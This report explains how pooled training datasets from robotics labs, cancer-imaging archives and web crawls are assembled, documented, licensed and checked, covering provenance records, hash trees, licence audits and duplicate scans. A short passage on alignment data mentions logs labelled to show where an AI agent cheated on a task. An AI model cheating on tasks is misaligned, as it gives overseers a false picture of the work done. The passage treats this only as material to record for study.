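# Trust and accountability in training datasets pooled from many institutions

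## What is a pooled training dataset, and who takes part in making one?

A pooled training dataset is a collection of examples, supplied by several independent parties, for training AI models. The parties may be university laboratories that record robots at work, hospitals that hold cancer scans, or the owners of millions of websites. A separate team, the curator, selects the contributions, converts them to a common format and combines them. Another organisation may store and distribute the result. Developers then train models on the pooled data, often without any contact with the people who produced it. The image generators Stable Diffusion, Midjourney and Google's Imagen were trained on parts of one such dataset, LAION-5B, as Hong, Hutson and colleagues note in *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025).

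### Why institutions pool data

Robotics researchers pool data because it is scarce. A language model can learn from text that people have already put on the web, but few people publish recordings of a robot arm's movements. A laboratory that makes its own recordings usually has data on only one type of robot, in one room, handling one set of objects. O'Neill, Rehman and colleagues (2023) argued in *Open X-Embodiment* that many narrow datasets combined would cover far more than any one of them, and tested whether a robot gains from other robots' data. They trained a model, RT-1-X, on recordings from nine types of robot arm. In five settings where the local laboratory had little data, they compared RT-1-X with the model that laboratory had built from its own recordings. RT-1-X did better in four of the five, and its mean success rate was 50% higher. Where a laboratory already had plenty of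 data, though, RT-1-X did worse than a model of the same design trained only on the local recordings. Only the far larger RT-2-X matched or beat the local model.

The same team also tested Google's robot on tasks that appeared only in recordings of a different arm, in a dataset called Bridge. A model trained on Google's own robot data succeeded 27.3% of the time, and one trained on the pooled data succeeded 75.8%. When the team removed Bridge from the pool and retrained the model, success fell to 42.8%. So a good part of the gain came from one other group's recordings, and not simply from having more data.

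The same shortage is worse in surgical robotics because ethics boards, privacy rules and proprietary machines all hinder recording. For *Open-H-Embodiment*, Nelson, Chen and colleagues (2026) gathered 780 hours of video with matching instrument movements from more than 50 institutions. The largest public dataset from a single surgical robot had been about 20 hours long. A model given extra training on the pooled data completed a full suturing task on a silicone pad in 5 of 20 attempts, while the base model completed none. The test was small, and it does not show how much of the benefit came from having many institutions rather than from a large set of surgical recordings.

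Hospitals produce plenty of cancer scans every day, but the scans are scattered across sites and repositories. *Empowering cancer research in Europe* (2025) lists this fragmentation as an obstacle to using them, along with inconsistent data, missing annotations and privacy concerns. A model trained on scans from one hospital may perform badly at another, where the patients and scanners differ, so developers want scans from many hospitals.

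By 2022 several companies had private collections of hundreds of millions or billions of captioned images. Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues (2022) built LAION-5B as a public equivalent so that researchers outside those companies could train comparable models and examine the training data.

Pooling separates the people who know the data from the people who use it. For example, O'Neill and colleagues converted 60 datasets of robot recordings to one file format so that they could be used together. For training, they kept one camera view from each dataset and reduced every movement to seven numbers for the position, rotation and opening of the gripper. But some laboratories had recorded absolute positions and others relative positions or speeds, and the team did not align the coordinate systems. The same seven numbers can therefore make two robots move in different directions. Someone in the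 original laboratory knows which convention applies and may remember problems such as a camera that slipped, but a developer elsewhere has only the written documentation.

Documenting a pooled dataset takes work, and it is not obvious who should do it. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence*, points out that copying a dataset does not use it up, but curating, documenting and hosting it take continuing effort. *Towards Accountability for Machine Learning Datasets* (2020) puts much of the blame for past dataset failures on how little the field values this work.

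### Three kinds of pool

Pools differ most, for present purposes, in how much the contributors know about them.

The organisers of an invited consortium know a great deal about its contributors. The Open X-Embodiment dataset joins 60 existing datasets from 34 laboratories, with more than a million trajectories from 22 types of robot. A trajectory is one recorded attempt at a task, with its images, instruction and movements. The paper also lists 21 institutions, presumably because one university can house several laboratories. It appeared under the collaboration's name, with several hundred individual authors, so an outsider can at least find out whom to ask. But a long list of contributors can hide heavy reliance on one or two of them. A few large datasets, from Google's robot and from a commercial arm, the xArm, supply most of the Open X-Embodiment trajectories. In the surgical pool, one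 company, CMR Surgical, supplied 489 of the 780 hours.

Medical imaging archives set rules for depositing data. The US National Cancer Institute funds The Cancer Imaging Archive, a public repository of scans and tissue images without patients' names. It held 287 datasets in 2026 and had supported more than 3,400 publications, according to the National Cancer Institute's *Powering Cancer Research*. A research group that wants to add a collection must first submit a proposal to an advisory group (The Cancer Imaging Archive, 2026). A sister project, the Imaging Data Commons, takes in collections from the archive and from several large cancer studies and converts them to DICOM, the standard file format of radiology. It holds over 100 terabytes of data that anyone can download free without registration, and more than 95% of the data is under a licence that permits commercial use, according to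 the National Cancer Institute's *Imaging Data Commons*.

Europe has chosen to link hospitals' collections and to control them more tightly. The EUropean Federation for CAncer IMages (EUCAIM) has 95 partners from 17 countries, according to Clínic Barcelona's *IDIBAPS participates in the creation of a European database of cancer images*. Hospitals join voluntarily and sign an agreement, and users cannot download scans to personal devices, according to the European Society of Radiology's *Cancer Image Europe*.

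People whose material ends up in web corpora have not agreed to contribute, and most do not know that they have. The raw material comes from Common Crawl, a non-profit organisation that has copied large parts of the web since 2008 and publishes a snapshot roughly every month. When Schuhmann and colleagues wrote, a recent snapshot covered about 3 billion pages. Their team, working through the non-profit LAION, searched these snapshots for images with alt text, the short description that a website attaches to a picture for people who cannot see it. They downloaded the images and used CLIP, an OpenAI model that scores how well a text fits a picture, to discard poor matches. This removed about 90% of some 50 billion images and left 5.85 billion pairs of image and text, with 2.32 billion in English, 2.26 billion in other languages and 1.27 billion in no clear language. LAION later withdrew the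 dataset because it contained links to suspected child abuse images. The cleaned successor holds about 5.5 billion pairs, according to *Structured Captions Improve Prompt Adherence in Text-to-Image Models (Re-LAION-Caption 19M)* (2025).

CommonPool is larger than LAION-5B and was built in much the same way. Gadre, Ilharco and colleagues (2023), in *DataComp*, began with Common Crawl snapshots from 2014 to 2022, which yielded about 88 billion candidate image-caption pairs. They tried to download around 40 billion and obtained 16.8 billion. Automatic filters for sexual and abusive content cut these to 13.6 billion, and removing images too close to standard test sets left 13.1 billion, from which the team drew 12.8 billion at random. No person looked at more than a tiny fraction of the data. Both LAION-5B and CommonPool are tables of web addresses and captions and do not contain the images themselves,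 so anyone who wants the images must run a program that downloads them from the original sites.

### The people and organisations involved

*The Subjects and Stages of AI Dataset Development* (Khan and Hanna, 2022) maps the stages of making a dataset to the people involved in each. Hong and colleagues extended the paper's list of roles to eleven for the web, where the person in a photograph, the photographer who owns the copyright, the firm that uploads the picture and the company that runs the site may all be different. Five roles are enough to compare the three kinds of pool.

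| Role | Open X-Embodiment | Imaging Data Commons | CommonPool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data subject: the person whom an item is about | Usually nobody; the recordings show robots and objects | The patient | Anyone in a picture or caption |
| Contributor: the party whose data enters the pool | 34 robotics laboratories | Hospitals, clinical trials, research groups | Websites and the people who post on them, mostly unawares |
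| Curator: the team that selects, converts and combines | The collaboration's researchers | Staff of The Cancer Imaging Archive and of the Commons | Gadre and colleagues |
| Host: the organisation that stores and distributes | The collaboration's open repository | The Commons, on Google's and Amazon's servers | Hugging Face for the table; the original sites for the images |
| Model developer: whoever trains on the pool | First the same researchers, then anyone | Anyone | Anyone |

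Suppose a clinic made a chest scan for the National Lung Screening Trial, a large American study. The patient is the data subject and the trial is the contributor. Before the scan can be made public, someone must remove whatever identifies the patient. The Cancer Imaging Archive had already done this for the first radiology collections in the Commons, as Fedorov, Longabaugh and colleagues explain in *National Cancer Institute Imaging Data Commons* (2023). The Commons team converts files to DICOM where needed, gives each item a permanent identifier, and keeps old versions available when a collection changes. Each file has a tag showing its licence.

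A developer can then train a model on the pooled scans. In *Vision Foundation Models for Computed Tomography*, Pai, Hadzic and colleagues (2025) used 148,000 scans of 32,643 patients from the Commons to train CT-FM, a general model for reading CT images. The scans came from 69 patient groups, though most came from the lung trial. Pai's team published the model so that others can adapt it to tasks such as outlining tumours. A hospital that does so will be using a model trained partly on the patient's scan, though the hospital is four or five steps removed from anyone who met the patient.

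A staff portrait on a company website takes a shorter and looser path. Common Crawl copies the page. The curators of CommonPool extract the picture's address and its caption, which may include the person's name, and a program marks where the face is. Hugging Face, a company that distributes datasets and models, publishes this information as a row in a table. A developer's script later fetches the portrait from the original website and blurs the face, unless the developer has turned blurring off. Nobody in this process has a reason to contact the person in the picture. Hong and colleagues counted 2.2 million downloads of the DataComp datasets, which include CommonPool and its smaller subsets.

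### Trust and accountability

Trust is reliance on something that one cannot check for oneself. A user of pooled data may be unable to check it for two reasons. The first is that there may be too much of it. A developer can open any picture in CommonPool, but not all 12.8 billion. The second is that the data may not contain the answer. A portrait doesn't show whether its subject agreed to the upload, and Pai's team cannot trace a CT scan without a name back to the patient to confirm a diagnosis. More computing power helps with the first problem but does little for the second, which depends on records that someone made at the time.

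Accountability concerns what happens when that reliance proves misplaced. Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, defines it as a relationship between an actor and a forum in which the actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. For datasets, it makes sense to add a duty of repair, since an explanation doesn't correct a faulty item that thousands of people have already copied. A pool is therefore accountable to the extent that a named party must explain a fault, repair it and bear the consequences.

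Responsibility for the Cancer Imaging Archive is fairly clear, at least on paper. One division of the National Cancer Institute pays for it, the institute's Cancer Imaging Program oversees the science, and the Frederick National Laboratory runs it under contract. With CommonPool, Common Crawl copied the web pages, a group of researchers selected from those copies, Hugging Face distributes the list, and the images remain on other people's servers, so each party can say that another is responsible. The curators of CommonPool and LAION-5B also said that they meant the data for research, but this advice was not binding. Developers still trained commercial image generators on LAION-5B, and the licence on CommonPool's list permits commercial use.

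### Alignment data

Alignment data is data meant to shape or test how an AI model behaves. It includes preference judgements, in which a person marks the better of two answers, and refusal examples, which pair a harmful request with the reply the developer wants. It also includes labelled records of misconduct, such as a log marked to show where an AI agent cheated on a task.

An organisation that took in such material from others would face difficulties already familiar in the three fields. The meaning of a stored preference depends on the instructions the judges had, which a later user cannot recover from the data. The seven numbers of a robot's movement present much the same problem. Logs of real conversations can expose private people, as scans can, and anything that a developer gathers from the open web includes material from people who never agreed to contribute. The motives are less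 similar, because a company that shares records of its own model's misconduct has an obvious reason to leave out the worst ones, while a robotics laboratory has little to gain from mislabelling a trajectory. Errors may also be harder to notice, because a robot trained on bad data drops things, while a model trained on bad preference data may simply behave as the faulty judgements recommend.

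## Can a pool show where each item came from?

Provenance is the record of where an item came from, the terms for using it, and how it has changed since. Some pools offer only a few pages describing the whole dataset, while a few keep a record for every file that outsiders can check by computer. Even the best of these records starts with someone's statement about the item, and if that statement is false, no later step can make it true.

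### Datasheets and metadata

The simplest record is a document for people to read. In *Datasheets for Datasets* (2021), Gebru and colleagues proposed that every dataset come with written answers to a standard set of questions: why its makers created it, what it contains, how they collected and processed it, what uses suit it, and who will distribute and maintain it. A good datasheet can include details that a form would have no box for, such as a camera that slipped halfway through a recording session. But it describes the dataset as a whole, so a developer who doubts one trajectory out of a million will probably find nothing about it. Even if every contributor to a pool writes a thorough datasheet, *The Data Provenance Initiative* (2023) points out that it is hard to combine hundreds of them into one usable document.

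Machine-readable metadata puts the description into fixed fields that software can search and compare. The most widely used format is Croissant, from the industry consortium MLCommons. The *Croissant Format Specification* (2026) requires each dataset to have a name, a description, a licence, a creator, a publication date and a web address. The current version, 1.1, also standardises how to record provenance as a chain of data, processing steps and the people or programs responsible. A curator can attach such a record to a whole dataset, one file, one column or a single value. In a set of labelled images, for example, the record can show which annotator supplied each label.

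About 700,000 datasets carried Croissant metadata in February 2026, according to MLCommons (2026), and the machine-learning conference NeurIPS requires it for new datasets. A dataset can have this metadata and still lack a usable history, because the specification requires the licence and creator but only recommends the provenance fields, and file checksums are optional.

An accurate entry can also omit the start of an item's history. One example in the specification is a file from "Web Crawl 2023-10", with the Common Crawl Foundation as the responsible party. For a staff portrait on a company website, an entry like that would name the organisation that copied the page but not the photographer or the employee.

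The Data & Trust Alliance, a group of large companies, published standards in 2024 with fields for a dataset's source, provenance and permitted uses. A company can ask a supplier to fill in these fields before it buys data, and software can then check whether they are complete. *SetGo* (2026) describes a tool that compares the licence field with a registry of recognised licences and, at its strictest setting, also requires complete provenance. Such checks catch a missing or misspelt licence, but they can't detect that somebody has attached a genuine licence to data they did not own.

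### Permanent identifiers

If a paper describes its training data only as "the lung trial scans", readers can't tell exactly which scans were used, because collections grow and curators correct mistakes. The Imaging Data Commons gives each revision of a file a new permanent identifier, and the old identifier still leads to the old version. Researchers can publish the identifiers they used, along with the search that produced them, so that readers can fetch the same files years later.

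Uniform records also help people find faults without opening the images. Fedorov and colleagues used one database query to find scan series in the lung trial whose slices had inconsistent geometry, a fault that makes a series unsuitable for some models.

The Commons occasionally deletes a file for good, for instance if someone discovers information in it that identifies the patient. A published list that includes the file then has a gap, and nobody else can repeat the original training exactly. The patient's interest seems clearly stronger, but "permanent" still has an exception. Users also rely on the Commons to send them the right file.

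### Fingerprints and hash trees

Hashes remove the need for that reliance. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length that serves as the file's fingerprint. The usual one, SHA-256, produces 256 bits. The same file always gives the same hash, changing one pixel gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to construct two different files with the same hash. A curator can list the hashes of all the files in a pool and sign the list with a private cryptographic key. Anyone with the matching public key can then confirm that the holder of the private key signed exactly that list.

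For a large pool the list is very long, and a contributor who wants to check one file should not have to download all of it. A hash tree, also called a Merkle tree, solves this problem. Suppose eight laboratories contribute one file each. The curator hashes the files to get h1 to h8, then joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair:

- h12, h34, h56 and h78 come from the four pairs of files;
- h1234 comes from h12 and h34, and h5678 comes from h56 and h78;
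- the root comes from h1234 and h5678.

The curator signs and publishes only the root. When the third laboratory asks for proof that its file is in the pool, the curator sends the hashes h4, h12 and h5678. The laboratory hashes its own file to get h3, combines h3 with h4 to get h34, combines h12 with h34 to get h1234, and combines h1234 with h5678. If the result equals the published root, the file is in the pool, unchanged. To fake the proof, the curator would have to find different data with the same hash.

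Each doubling of the pool adds one hash to the proof. For the 12.8 billion items in the web corpus CommonPool, a proof would need 34 hashes, or about one kilobyte.

The proof covers the contents of the signed list, but it does not show that a developer trained on that list and nothing else. Cryptographers are working on proofs about training itself, though *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) notes that these mean little without credible claims about the data.

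A hash tree also cannot ensure that the first statement about an item is true. If a laboratory marks a failed grasp as a success, the tree will preserve the wrong label. *Don't Trust the Label* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Books3 dataset held 196,640 books from a pirate library and circulated under the MIT licence, which lets anyone reuse a work almost freely. A signed hash tree over Books3 would have guaranteed that every user received the same pirated books with the same false licence.

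A contributor that signs a statement about its data is identified as the source and can't easily deny the statement later. This helps with accountability even where it doesn't make the statement more accurate.

### How licences go missing

Most pools have nothing like a signed hash tree, and their records get worse as people copy and recombine datasets. The Data Provenance Initiative, a group of volunteer researchers, measured this problem in 44 popular collections of text data for fine-tuning language models, which together contain 1,858 datasets. Several of the collections are alignment data, including Anthropic's published set of human preference judgements. The researchers traced each dataset's licence by hand through papers, code repositories and web pages, then compared their findings with the licences displayed on three websites.

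| Share of the 1,858 datasets | GitHub | Hugging Face | Papers with Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Website shows no licence | 72% | 69% | 70% |
| Website is more permissive than the licence the team found | 29% | 27% | 16% |
| Website and team agree | 43% | 35% | 54% |

After the hand search, only about 30% of datasets were left without a licence. Where a website showed no licence, the dataset's makers had stated one elsewhere in 60% to 69% of cases, depending on the website.

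The second row counts a blank field as more permissive than a non-commercial licence, so it includes missing labels as well as contradictory ones. Outright contradictions were rarer. On Hugging Face, 122 of the 432 datasets that the team classed as non-commercial or academic-only (28%) had a label that allowed commercial use. Mahari and colleagues think this was usually an innocent mistake, made when people uploading a dataset assumed that the licence on the accompanying code also covered the data.

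The Initiative's later audit, *Bridging the Data Provenance Gap Across Text, Speech and Video* (Longpre, Singh and colleagues, 2024), covered the terms of the sources as well as the licences on 3,916 datasets. Only 25% of the text datasets had a non-commercial licence, but 99.8% of the text, measured by volume, had a non-commercial restriction on at least one source. This was often because an OpenAI model had written some of it, and OpenAI's terms forbid using its output to build competing models. The equivalent figures were 78% for speech and 99% for video, where much of the material came from YouTube. The researchers treat it as an open legal question whether such terms bind a developer who never agreed to them, so the figures measure lost information and are not a count of violations.

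Pooling made it harder to tell which datasets a company could use commercially. Longpre and colleagues found many such datasets in collections that did not identify them. A cautious developer then has to give up the whole collection. Labelling each item with its source and the contributor's licence would avoid this, and may also help trace poisoned data.

Licence terms continue to disappear after training. Jewitt and colleagues followed 232,270 chains, each made up of a dataset on Hugging Face, a model trained on it, and an application on GitHub that uses the model. In 62.3% of the chains, at least one of the three had no stated licence. Where all three had one, the application had the same type of licence as the dataset 95.1% of the time when the dataset's licence was permissive, but only 4.7% of the time when it was share-alike, which requires anyone who adapts the work to pass on the same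 terms.

The 95.1% is less reassuring than it looks, because developers who put a permissive licence on everything without looking at the data would produce much the same figure. An earlier audit, *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026), found that only 3.5% of permissively labelled datasets included the licence text, which these licences require people to pass on. The low figure for share-alike also has a weakness, since it counts a licence as lost whenever a model's maker decided that the model is not an adaptation of its training data. Both audits could cover only models whose makers list their training data, about 7% of those on Hugging Face.

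A tenth of the unlicensed datasets accounted for 89.5% of the cases in which a model acquired a definite licence that its training data lacked. ImageNet-1K and The Pile, two of the most heavily used training sets, were among the unlicensed datasets with the widest reach. Clarifying the licensing status of a few dozen old datasets might therefore do more good than asking thousands of developers to be careful.

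### Duplicates in medical imaging

In medical imaging, a copy that can't be traced to its original can undermine research as well as record-keeping. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, many teams trained models to detect the disease on chest scans, using public datasets that other people had assembled from other datasets. *Common Pitfalls and Recommendations for Using Machine Learning to Detect and Prognosticate for COVID-19* (2021), a review of this research by Roberts and colleagues, calls these "Frankenstein datasets". In one case, the curators had combined several datasets without realising that one of them already contained another.

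A duplicated scan can inflate a model's test score if one copy is in the training data and another is in the test data. Suppose a model is right about 70% of new scans, and 200 of the 1,000 scans in its test set were also in its training set. If it has memorised those 200, it gets all of them right, along with 560 of the other 800. It scores 76%, but a hospital that buys it will get 70% accuracy on new scans. A model that memorises more gains more from the overlap, so the test can also rank the worse of two models first. Roberts and colleagues found no model fit for clinical use among the 62 studies that passed their quality screening, although duplicates were only one of several problems.

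The International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC) runs a public archive of skin lesion photographs and has based a series of competitions on it. In *Analysis of the ISIC Image Datasets* (2022), Cassidy and colleagues compared the competition datasets from 2016 to 2020 and found thousands of duplicate images. Much of the duplication was harmless as long as people used one year's data at a time, but someone who merged several years to get a larger training set could end up testing a model on images it had been trained on.

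*Copycats* (Jiménez-Sánchez et al., 2024) examined public medical datasets on Kaggle and Hugging Face, where any user can upload a new version, and found duplicates, vague licences, missing metadata and a lack of permanent identifiers. Matching hashes would find exact duplicates in minutes, but altered copies are harder to find because shrinking a scan or saving it in another format changes its hash completely. Converting a DICOM file to an ordinary picture also removes the identifiers in its header. Software can search for similar images, but chest X-rays of different people look quite alike, so this method both misses copies and raises false alarms.

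Comparing images can also miss two different scans of the same patient, which give a model a similar but smaller unfair advantage. A curator needs a patient code to keep such scans on the same side of the split, but two archives that received scans from one hospital may have given the patient different codes. Only a record from the hospital, or from whoever removed the names, can show whether two codes refer to the same patient.

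### New tools in 2026

Sourcelume is designed to make provenance a normal part of building a dataset. It adds signatures and a registry to existing formats such as Croissant and does not introduce a new vocabulary, according to *The Apache® Software Foundation Announces New Top-Level Projects* (2026). The foundation, a non-profit that looks after open-source software, made Sourcelume a top-level project in August 2026.

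*Tiny model, full provenance* (Nierbeck and Goodyear, 2026) describes two types of record. A dataset record covers the dataset's origin, licence and chain of custody. In a model record, the model's producer lists the datasets used in training and the amount of text from each, and marks the list as complete, partial or undisclosed. Laws that require developers to publish a summary of their training data could make such lists more common.

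The project tested the dataset record on Mímir, a public training corpus from the Danish Foundation Models project, using details from tables in the corpus's own report. The test showed that the format can hold the documentation of a real pool, but it could not have exposed a mistake in the report, because the information came from there. Nierbeck and Goodyear acknowledge that Sourcelume does not determine whether claims are true. It is meant to put each claim in a fixed public place where others can dispute it. This works only if someone with better knowledge of the data, such as the original contributor, checks the claims.

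*RoboLineage* (2026) describes software that records the origins of robot data and the decisions made about it. A team improving a robot repeatedly records attempts at a task, chooses which to train on, trains a new version and tests it. The software links each attempt to the evidence for accepting or rejecting it. Before training starts, it freezes the chosen attempts in a list with content hashes, and it ties the trained model to that list. If the robot later behaves oddly, the team can trace the model back to the individual recordings and the reasons for including them.

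The system also writes a profile of each robot, including its coordinate frames and timing. Users of the Open X-Embodiment pool lack this information when the same seven numbers make two robots move in different directions.

AI agents do much of the reviewing. In a test on 500 attempts at 25 tasks, their decisions about how to use each attempt agreed with the experts' consensus 96.4% of the time. Of the 194 attempts that the experts had rejected, the agents let about 4 into the training set. The record keeps each decision and the evidence behind it, so a later reviewer could find such mistakes. The experiments covered a team's routine for retraining its own robots. In a pool of 34 laboratories, every laboratory would have to keep such records from the start, but most of the Open X-Embodiment recordings existed before the pool did.

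### The cost of full provenance

The main practical objection to detailed provenance is that it takes too many resources for a dataset of billions of items. This objection has some technical support. Kosyfaki, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Temporal Attribution Analytics in Dataflows*, note that in systems that process continuous streams of data, a full record of which inputs led to which outputs can grow faster than the data. They propose a smaller record that tracks how much data passes between parts of a system over time, without following every item.

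But the fast growth occurs when each output depends on many inputs, as a running average does. Curators of a web corpus mostly keep or discard items, so each item in the finished pool has one origin, and the record grows in proportion to the pool. A SHA-256 hash for every item in CommonPool would take about 410 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard disk. The objection is stronger for synthetic data, where a model may write one example based on many others.

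The Stack v2, a large collection of source code for training language models, has detailed records of where each file came from. The code was taken from Software Heritage, a public archive. According to *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026), each file has permanent identifiers for its content and for the version of the project it came from, along with the project's name, the dates of changes and any licence that a scanner detected. But code is an unusually easy case. Programmers use version-control software that logs each change for their own purposes, and many put a licence file in the project, so the curators of The Stack v2 inherited those records.

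Writing metadata has also become quick. A person takes 15 to 30 minutes to write a Croissant description of one dataset. *Croissant Baker* (Al Attrach, Fani and colleagues, 2026) presents a program that produces one in at most about 32 seconds, even for a hospital database of 886 million rows. The program runs on the hospital's own computers, so it can be used where a data use agreement forbids uploading the data. In tests against existing descriptions, it correctly identified the type of data in each field at least 97% of the time.

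The program reads the files' names, sizes, types and hashes. A person still has to supply the licence and the creator, which is the laborious part of recording provenance. The Data Provenance Initiative needed lawyers and AI researchers to trace 1,858 datasets, sometimes through a chain of repositories and papers, and still found no licence for almost a third. Each dataset's makers could have recorded its licence and creator in a few minutes when they released it.

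The objection that recording origins takes too much work is weak for hashes and source labels, which any pool could record. It is also weak for licences in an invited consortium, where the curator can ask the contributors. It is much stronger for rights and consent on the open web. Common Crawl can record the address of a staff portrait on a company website and the date it was copied, but someone would have to write to the company to learn whether the employee agreed to the picture, and no curator can do that for 12.8 billion items.

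## Who may contribute, and what is checked before data is admitted?

An admission check is any test of a contributor or its data before the data joins a pool. Faults are easiest to fix at this stage, because the contributor still has the originals and nobody has trained a model on the data yet. The checks range from a short online form to weeks of work on one hospital's scans. Curators of web corpora never deal with contributors.

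### Taking the contributor's word

Open X-Embodiment, a shared pool of robot recordings, accepts only datasets that are already public under a permissive licence allowing commercial use. A laboratory fills in an online form for each dataset it wants to add. By completing the form, the laboratory confirms that its institution gave permission "when necessary" and that it obeyed the law in making the data. The laboratory also describes the dataset's origin and features, so that users can later select, for example, every recording from a wrist camera.

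The form can prevent honest oversights. A researcher who has never thought about a licence must choose one, and a researcher who is unsure whether the university owns the recordings has a reason to ask. But the form doesn't catch the error if a researcher wrongly believes that the university owns them. Converting the files to the common format exposes missing or unreadable ones, but it doesn't catch every problem. The pool's coordinate systems remain unaligned after conversion, which can cause errors in a robot trained on the data.

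Medical archives also take the contributor's word about rights, but they are stricter about who gives it. Under The Cancer Imaging Archive's *Data Submission Agreement* (2022), an authorised officer certifies that the hospital collected the data lawfully, with patients' consent or a proper waiver. The hospital is responsible for actual damages caused by its own negligence or lawbreaking. For the European cancer atlas EUCAIM, the hospital's legal representative must sign. *How the First Medical Imaging Cancer Atlas EUCAIM Was Populated* (Penadés Blasco, Cerdá Alberich and colleagues, 2025) explains that the person handling the request may be a researcher with no power to bind the hospital. A signature can't make a patient's consent valid, but an officer who exposes the hospital to a claim by signing has more reason to check that consent than someone filling in a web form.

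### One submission to The Cancer Imaging Archive

The Cancer Imaging Archive says its advisory group first considers whether a proposed collection fills a gap in current research, differs from what the archive already holds, is large enough to support conclusions and comes with enough documentation. The group can accept the proposal, reject it or ask for clarification. It used to review proposals monthly and now does so quarterly.

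The next step is to remove whatever identifies the patients. MD Anderson Cancer Center, a hospital in Texas, contributed scans of people who had radiotherapy for head and neck cancer. *Imaging and clinical data archive for head and neck squamous cell carcinoma* describes how the hospital and the archive each installed the same program, which gave every patient a code and deleted identifying details from the file headers. Under the current agreement, a hospital does a first round of this de-identification on site, then sends the files encrypted.

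Curators at the University of Arkansas for Medical Sciences look for identifying details that the program missed. A name may remain in a technician's comment or in the image itself, and software can sometimes reconstruct a recognisable face from a head scan. *The Tools of TCIA* (Rutherford, 2023) describes the aim as zero tolerance, which means that a person must see every piece of data. Software collects the header text into a report that can exceed a million rows and highlights suspicious entries for the curators to read. The curators also examine the images, and The Cancer Imaging Archive says that the full collection is inspected a second time before release.

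According to slides from the National Cancer Institute, one head and neck collection from MD Anderson contains 624,957 images from 887 patients. Looking at the images one at a time would take 121 hours, or about three working weeks. The curators now use a viewer that merges all the slices of a scan series into a few pictures. One of these keeps the brightest value at each point, so white lettering on any slice stands out. With this viewer, the job takes an hour and a half.

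The figures for every collection on the slides work out to 0.7 seconds per image and 1.5 seconds per series, so they look like estimates based on a standard pace rather than timings of real work. The curators aren't trying to judge whether a scan matches its diagnosis, and 1.5 seconds would be too short for that, though it may be enough to notice a name.

Curators spend much of their time repairing files. In *Reengineering Workflow for Curation of DICOM Datasets*, Bennett, Smith and colleagues (2018) explain why hospitals submit so many faulty ones. Hospitals organise their records around treatment, which has different needs from research. Researchers often alter the files with home-made scripts, and files that work on one manufacturer's equipment may fail on another's. Correcting the inconsistencies took about two minutes per patient, or more than eight hours for a submission of 250 patients.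 The team then wrote a tool that proposes corrections for all the patients at once for a curator to approve, which cut the job to under nine minutes. Curators can also compare image hashes to find a patient who has entered the archive twice under different codes.

One serious fault still got through. In a collection of more than 1,000 patients, a botched de-identification had given individual image slices their own spatial reference codes, so software could no longer identify the slices as parts of one volume. Nobody was checking for this kind of damage at the time, and the collection sat in the archive for years before users complained. Earlier users had looked only at the images and ignored the spatial information.

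### A hospital's experience of supplying EUCAIM

La Fe hospital in Valencia went through a similar process as a contributor. Before signing a transfer agreement, it had to supply a statement that it complied with European privacy law, made by either its data protection officer or the hospital itself. It also needed approval or an exemption from its ethics committee, and an assessment of privacy risks if the law required one. The committee allowed the hospital to use existing scans without asking each patient for consent. Penadés Blasco and colleagues report that ethics applications often needed significant revision.

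Staff then replaced names and patient numbers with codes on a restricted computer, deleted risky header fields and threw out screenshots. A second program, designed for EUCAIM, replaced each patient's code with a hash and kept no link back to the person. Checking by hand was slow and inconsistent at first, so the team automated much of it, but people still review images derived from the original scans.

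| Source of the studies | Identified | Prepared |
|---|---|---|
| PRIMAGE, a finished research project | 878 | 878 |
| CHAIMELEON, a continuing research project | 5,346 | 5,346 |
| Clinical trials | 6,260 | 4,668 |
| Total | 12,484 | 10,892 |

The whole shortfall of 1,592 studies was in the clinical trials, and the paper gives no reason for it. There had been extra questions about whether the hospital or the sponsor owned the trial scans, and some trials were still running, so some of the missing studies may have arrived later.

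EUCAIM can also reject a dataset, or send it back for more work, if the estimated risk of someone re-identifying a patient exceeds a threshold. *Building trust and privacy in cross-border health data sharing* (Martínez Martínez, de Marco and colleagues, 2026) describes the software that estimates this risk.

The strictest privacy check, removing any link to the patient, makes some later corrections impossible. If La Fe discovers that it attached the wrong diagnosis to someone, it may have no way to tell EUCAIM which scans to correct. The Cancer Imaging Archive has the same problem with European contributors, who must destroy any key that links codes to patients and who acknowledge that the archive will be unable to withdraw one person's scans on request. Contributors elsewhere may keep a key as long as they never share it with the archive.

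### Watching every robot recording

Robot recordings raise fewer privacy problems, so inspectors can concentrate on quality. Hou, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *RoboMIND 2.0*, describe a dataset of 310,000 recordings of two-armed robots, all made by people steering the robots by remote control. At the end of each day, staff check a random sample and report problems to the operators. Quality-control staff then watch the video of every remaining recording and judge it against twelve criteria:

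- unintended contact with nearby objects;
- jerky or hesitant motion;
- more than one attempt at a grasp;
- a collision before the grasp;
- corrupted data, such as dropped frames;
- an object that falls or lands in the wrong place;
- unnecessary detours;
- excessive speed;
- camera faults, such as flicker or a frozen view;
- a shaking or unstable arm;
- a breach of the recording protocol, such as stopping before the arm is back in its starting position;
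- moving something that should have stayed still.

Inspectors note the time and nature of each fault, and the team discards, corrects or re-records the attempt. The recordings run to more than 1,000 hours, which would take one person 25 working weeks to watch once at normal speed. The detailed inspection takes longer because it is done in slow motion or frame by frame.

This procedure should catch most visible carelessness, but it is much less likely to catch faults that don't show in a video. A recording looks the same whichever coordinate convention the robot used, and a short delay between the camera and the log of the arm's movements would be hard to see. The criteria also don't cover the written descriptions of each stage of a task, which a language model produced.

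Hou's team controlled the operators and could ask for a new recording the next day, which a pool's curators usually can't do. If the Open X-Embodiment curators had found that a camera slipped during recording in a three-year-old dataset, they could have dropped the recordings or kept them with a warning, but they probably couldn't have replaced them.

### Open upload and the web

Anyone can upload recordings to Hugging Face's website in the format used by LeRobot, the company's free software library for robot learning. *OpenGVL* (Budzianowski, Wiśnios and colleagues, 2025) puts the number of datasets at over 13,000. *LeRobot* (Cadene, Aliberts and colleagues, 2026) reports more than 16,000 as of September 2025, from over 2,200 contributors. More than half of the datasets came from the SO-100 and SO-101, robot arms that cost about €225 to build. Datasets for these arms average about 15 recordings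 each, while those for the Panda, a far more expensive arm common in research laboratories, average almost 1,600.

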